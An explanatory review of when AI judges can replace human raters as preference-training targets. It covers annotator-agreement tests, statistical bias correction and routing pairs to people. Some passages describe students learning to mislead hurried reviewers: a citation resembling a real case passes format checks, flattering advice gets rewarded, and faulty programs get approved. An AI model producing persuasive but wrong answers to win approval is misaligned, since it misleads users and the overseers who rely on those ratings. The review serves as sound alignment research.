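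An AI teacher can cause this without any human labels, if what persuades the teacher also persuades hurried people. The legal experiment offers a plausible case. In a sample of the trained model's answers, the researchers found 12 mentions of court cases, and all 12 passed an automatic check of their format. One was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Most readers wouldn't spot the difference. (The paper argues that citations like these impress lay readers but doesn't test it.)

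A lawyer might recognise the wrong name, and anyone with a legal database could look it up. Expert review adds knowledge that ordinary raters lack, and assisted review gives raters ways to check the answer themselves, such as sources, software tests, more time or a simulated outcome. An AI assistant can help by pointing out a suspicious claim, but it shouldn't be the teacher or a closely related model, which would probably miss the same errors. It should also point to evidence the rater can check, because a persuasive explanation from the assistant can mislead people just as the student's answer can.

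Careful review is expensive, so a developer can collect quick judgements on all the prompts and have experts check a random sample of the same answers for errors. If approval keeps rising while the experts find more errors, the quick judgements are no longer a good test. Detecting a rise in wrong answers from 20% to 35% takes about 135 checked answers per checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500, so the experts could still miss a student that becomes misleading slowly.

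## When are an AI teacher's preferences an acceptable target?

Checks during training can show that a student has gone wrong, but a developer would rather know beforehand whether a teacher can replace human raters. The teacher's rate of agreement with human labels can't show this alone, because what counts as a good rate depends on how often people agree with each other. Two recent statistical tests measure whether the teacher matches a group of human raters about as well as another person would.

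### How does the alternative annotator test work?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare a model with at least three people who have labelled the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough. The test has four steps:

1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, see whether the model's label or that person's label matches more of the remaining people.
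3. Test whether the model does at least as well as the person overall, after deducting a cost allowance from the person's result.
4. Repeat this for every person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each compare 100 pairs of answers, and we check whether Ana or the model agrees more with Ben and Chloe. On 74 pairs, Ana and the model agree with them equally, either because Ana and the model chose the same answer or because Ben and Chloe disagreed with each other. The model agrees with them more on 12 of the remaining pairs, and Ana does on 14. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well as Ana on 86% of pairs and she does at least as well as the model on 88%, so she leads by two percentage points.

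With a cost allowance of 0.2, the model wins if Ana's true lead is clearly below 20 points. Her measured lead is two points, so the model wins. In a sample this small, chance could easily move her measured lead by 10 points, but it is very unlikely to move it by 18. With an allowance of 0.1, the model narrowly loses, because if Ana's true lead were 10 points, her measured lead would be two points or less about 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit.

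The allowance accounts for people costing more than models. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A model can be somewhat worse than the people it replaces and still pass, and it gets the most leeway when it replaces experts. That may be a sensible trade for a researcher who needs many labels. It is harder to defend for a training target, because training exaggerates small preferences and developers tend to hire experts where mistakes matter most.

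The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a suitable prompt, at least one model passed on each of nine datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people compared chatbots' answers.

### What if each rater labels different pairs?

In most preference collections, a large pool of people label a few pairs each, so there is no fixed group to compare the model with. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, get around this by measuring agreement across the whole pool. They draw a random sample of items, take three human labels for each and calculate Krippendorff's alpha. Then they replace one of the three labels with the model's and calculate it again. They do this 300 times, and the model passes if agreement stays within an allowance in at least 95% of the repeats. The allowance is

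0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.28, the model may lower it by 0.072. If it is 0.88, the model may lower it by only 0.012.

About 100 items are often enough for the test. In simulations with 100 items, 88% of models that were more accurate than the simulated raters passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues also tested 18 models on 20 real datasets, though not every model on every dataset. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The result depended mainly on the task. On MultiPref, a preference dataset that Miranda and colleagues built to study when to get labels from people and when from models, human agreement was 0.28. Including Gemini 3.1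 Pro's labels raised it to 0.33, and including GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24.

### What can a teacher get wrong and still pass?

A teacher can pass either test even if all its mistakes favour the same kind of answer. Suppose each rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and makes random mistakes. The teacher picks it 85% of the time, but all its mistakes favour the longer answer. It matches a given rater on 71% of pairs, while two raters match each other on 68%, so it would usually pass. But if the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, the teacher picks the longer one 65% of the time. A student trained on its labels would learn to write longer answers. The tests also can't detect mistakes that the teacher shares with people.

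Both tests also use a fixed set of answers, but the student's answers change during training. In Gans's example, the proxy overrates a rare, poor answer that would appear in only about four of 100 test pairs. A teacher with the same fault could get all four wrong and still pass, yet that answer eventually displaces the others during training. A pass on the starting model's answers is therefore good evidence only for the early part of training, and the developer needs to repeat the test on the student's newer answers.

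Changing the teacher's prompt is another reason to repeat the test. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a judge that accepts or rejects answers after seeing a few labelled examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose 29.5 points above the human consensus on one benchmark, although the answers hadn't changed.

A pass also means little if people barely agree with each other. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

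### How can a few human labels correct many AI ones?

A teacher that fails these tests can still be useful if the developer measures its bias. Suppose the teacher compares 10,000 pairs of answers from a new student and an old one, and picks the new student's answer 64% of the time. People also label a random sample of 500 pairs. On those 500, the teacher picks the new student 63% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The teacher overstates the new student's win rate by eight points, so the corrected rate is 56%.

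Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected rate is right on average and gives its variance:

p(1 − p)/N + (d − (p − θ)²)/n

p is the teacher's win rate, θ is the human win rate, and d is the share of pairs on which the two disagree. N is the number of pairs that only the teacher labelled, and n is the number that both labelled. If the teacher agrees with people on 75% of pairs, the variance is 0.00051 and the 95% margin of error is ±4.4 points.

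The 500 human labels alone would give 55%, also with a margin of 4.4 points. The 10,000 AI labels have therefore added nothing. Another way to write the correction shows why:

55% + (64% − 63%) = 56%

The AI labels contribute only the last part, a one-point adjustment, which suggests that the 500 pairs were slightly less favourable to the new student than the rest. The adjustment helps only if the teacher's preferences closely track people's from pair to pair. A refinement called PPI++ gives the adjustment less weight when the teacher is less reliable.

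| Teacher and people agree on | Margin, simple correction | Margin, best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±4.8 points | ±4.0 points |
| 75% | ±4.4 points | ±3.8 points |
| 85% | ±3.5 points | ±3.2 points |
| 90% | ±2.8 points | ±2.7 points |

AI judges often agree with people on only about 70% of preference pairs. At that rate, even with the best weighting, the 10,000 AI labels are worth only about 80 extra human labels, compared with about 800 at 90% agreement.

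*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a real case in which a version of GPT-4 won 76.0% of 5,360 human comparisons and an AI judge agreed with the human labels 68.34% of the time. With agreement that low and a win rate that high, the simple correction would be less precise than the human labels alone, whatever win rate the judge's labels gave. The paper describes a classifier trained to predict which comparisons the judge and people will agree on.

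### Can the correction go into training?

A corrected win rate tells a developer how good a student is, but most of the 10,000 labels behind it are still uncorrected. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the loss that direct preference optimisation minimises:

loss on AI labels − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

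The average covers the pairs that both the AI teacher and humans have labelled. Where the two labels match, the difference is zero. Where they conflict, the correction subtracts the contribution of the teacher's label and adds that of the human label. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, each pair is also weighted to account for that.

The researchers prove that the student's reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

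(1/β) × (√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × error in the weights)

where β is the KL penalty and v measures how flexible the student is. With accurate weights, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as both kinds of label accumulate, even if the teacher is biased. Ordinary training on biased labels has no such guarantee. Since v is presumably huge for a language model, the formula is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting the size of the shortfall. It also makes the human labels look more productive than they may be. At d = 0.25, they seem to go four times as far, but in the win-rate example the same disagreement rate gave no gain at all.

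A second method in the paper doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. Part of its error is the error in the teacher's preferences multiplied by the error in the weights, so that part disappears if either the preferences or the weights are correct. But the method's guarantee also assumes that the teacher's preference estimates approach people's, which is much of what a developer would want to establish.

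In the experiments, the first method received correct labels for 20% of the pairs. The table shows how often automatic judges preferred the students' answers.

| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversation | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversation, small model as teacher | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

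The correction recovered most of the loss, but the first three rows don't test it against a biased teacher, because Xia and colleagues made those "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the correct ones at random. The last row uses a real AI teacher with its own biases, although a larger model provided the labels meant to represent human preferences. The comparison also lacks a student trained only on the 20% of pairs with correct labels. The win rates suggest that such a student might have done nearly as well.

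A developer can also use human labels to improve the teacher's labels one by one. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) fits a small probe to human labels to recover preferences that the judge's final verdict misses. Students trained on the probe's labels outperformed those trained on the verdicts in four of five set-ups and matched them in the fifth. The probe is specific to the kind of data it was trained on, so new kinds of prompts would need new human labels.

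### Which pairs should people label?

Random samples are good for measuring bias, but they spend many human labels on pairs that the teacher already gets right. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, send people the pairs that the teacher has probably got wrong. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice:

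- **Strong support:** keep the AI label.
- **Strong opposition:** reverse the label without asking anyone.
- **Weaker opposition:** ask a person.

The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels with the strongest support, and then the process starts again. With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of a set of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly.

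Xu and colleagues also trained students on the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared them with their starting model.

| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs relabelled | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected pairs relabelled | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because some of the "human" labels had been changed. The researchers first trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. They did this to remove raters' mistakes, and Claude did rate the students trained on the altered labels higher. But the reversals also made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, and the selection method relies on a reward model's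 predictions.

Real raters would be less reliable, particularly on the difficult pairs this method sends them, so several people should label each of those pairs. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. They estimate each rater's reliability and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

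More seriously, this kind of routing can miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always picks the more formal answer, the reward model learns to support that choice strongly, so the routing doesn't send those pairs to a person. Xu and colleagues do ask people about a few strongly supported labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, or at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. That is enough to notice a teacher that has badly misunderstood the task, but not a mild preference for formality.

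A developer can avoid this blind spot by giving every pair some chance of being labeled by a person. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) proposes drawing pairs at random with set, nonzero probabilities. If doubtful pairs have a 20% chance of being drawn and the rest have a 2% chance, each doubtful pair drawn counts 5 times in the average and each other pair drawn counts 50 times. The developer can then use the same human labels to fix likely mistakes and measure the teacher's overall bias.

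The right number of human labels depends on how often the teacher is wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025), which studied ordinary labelling tasks, recommends having people relabel a share of the data equal to the AI's error rate, plus a buffer. With a 10% buffer, results on four of six datasets nearly matched those from fully human labels. If a teacher disagrees with people on 30% of preference pairs, people would have to relabel at least a third of the pairs under this rule, far more than the 6% or 7% in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

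Other methods route comparisons by confidence. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes an earlier method by Jung and colleagues that escalates a comparison when a judge's confidence is low and guarantees a target rate of agreement with humans. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* uses a reward model trained on human preferences for most comparisons, but relies on a strong AI judge when that model's confidence is low. According to the paper, such reward models do poorly on unfamiliar inputs, where strong judges do better.

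Whether a conflicting AI label is a mistake or an improvement depends on the kind of question.

### A task with a checkable answer

The best argument for using an AI teacher's preferences is that the teacher may be right more often than human raters. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, hurried raters approved many faulty programs, and an AI teacher doesn't get tired of checking. Omar and colleagues could compare models with known answers on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, where people label small images. People were right 94% of the time on average, and nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate. Eight of those nine passed the test.

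The same dataset also supports using human preferences, since the other 36 combinations were less accurate than the average person. People can notice problems that a correctness test misses, such as code that their team couldn't maintain.

When the target is the correct answer, neither people's preferences nor the AI teacher's matter in themselves. The developer should compare both with known answers and use the more accurate one. There is no reason to give the teacher an allowance for being cheaper, and Calderon and colleagues set this allowance to zero when testing whether a model outperforms people. If a program can check the answer, the developer may not need preference labels for correctness.

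### A safety rule written by an accountable body

The case for AI labels as a target is strongest when the AI teacher applies a rule written by people with the authority to set it. Suppose a hospital board decides that its chatbot must never advise a patient to change a dose without asking a clinician. The board has the authority to make this rule and has to answer for it. A crowdworker who thinks the rule is too strict has no such authority, and their labels would quietly replace the board's policy with their own. An AI teacher can apply the same text to every answer, and the board can reword the rule if it dislikes the results.

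But the rule doesn't settle every case. For example, a patient might ask what to do about a missed tablet, and the chatbot might answer that most people just take the next one on time. If the teacher decides whether that counts as changing a dose, the board no longer controls what its rule means.

The board's labels are therefore the human labels that matter most. Calderon and colleagues have a version of their test for a single trusted expert. A board member would label a sample of cases, and the teacher would pass if it matched those labels about as well as trained raters did.

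A public body may also need to know how different groups understand its rule. Omar and colleagues studied DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety. Four models passed the test when the researchers pooled all raters. When they ran it separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

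### Everyday advice

Advice for the undergraduate who wants to email a professor can't be checked against a known answer or a board. People rating it quickly may consider only whether it is pleasant to read, so their ratings can reward flattery and advice that turns out badly. An AI teacher with a good rubric could rate the advice on whether it is likely to work.

The argument for using human preferences is that people have to live with the advice and know better than an AI teacher whether it helps them. Models have also missed things that people agree on. One of Calderon and colleagues' datasets rated emotional support for queer young people on ten aspects. All the 2024 models did well on sensitivity, but all failed on four other aspects, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. Newer models have similar gaps. On the Loneliness dataset, human agreement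 was 0.90, and replacing one of three human labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

Human judgement is the better target for advice if people have had time to see how the advice worked out. AI labels can replace it at scale if they are corrected with a random sample of those judgements. The correction can only be as good as the human labels it uses, so correcting an AI teacher with hurried ratings would bring the flattery back.

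### A contested moral question

Suppose a user asks whether it would be wrong to skip a brother's wedding after a family quarrel. The best argument for using an AI teacher on a question like this is that it may reflect the common view better than any one human rater. On Scruples, a collection of people's moral judgements about real-life stories, human agreement was only 0.38, and it rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels were included. A teacher is also more consistent, so two users with the same quarrel are less likely to get opposite verdicts.

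But on a moral question, higher agreement may just mean that minority views have disappeared. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels like these, the best possible judge under their test always sides with the majority. If 60% of people think skipping the wedding is fine, that judge labels it fine every time, and a student trained on its labels can't learn that 40% disagree. For such cases, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter variant of their test that also fails a model whose labels are much more consistent than people's.

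Human labels alone don't solve this, because ordinary preference training can turn a 60/40 split into near unanimity. A developer could instead train the student to explain the main views and leave the decision to the user. The teacher would then judge whether an answer describes each view fairly, and the people who hold that view can best check this. A model would be an acceptable teacher here only if it passed the test separately among people who would skip the wedding and people who would go.
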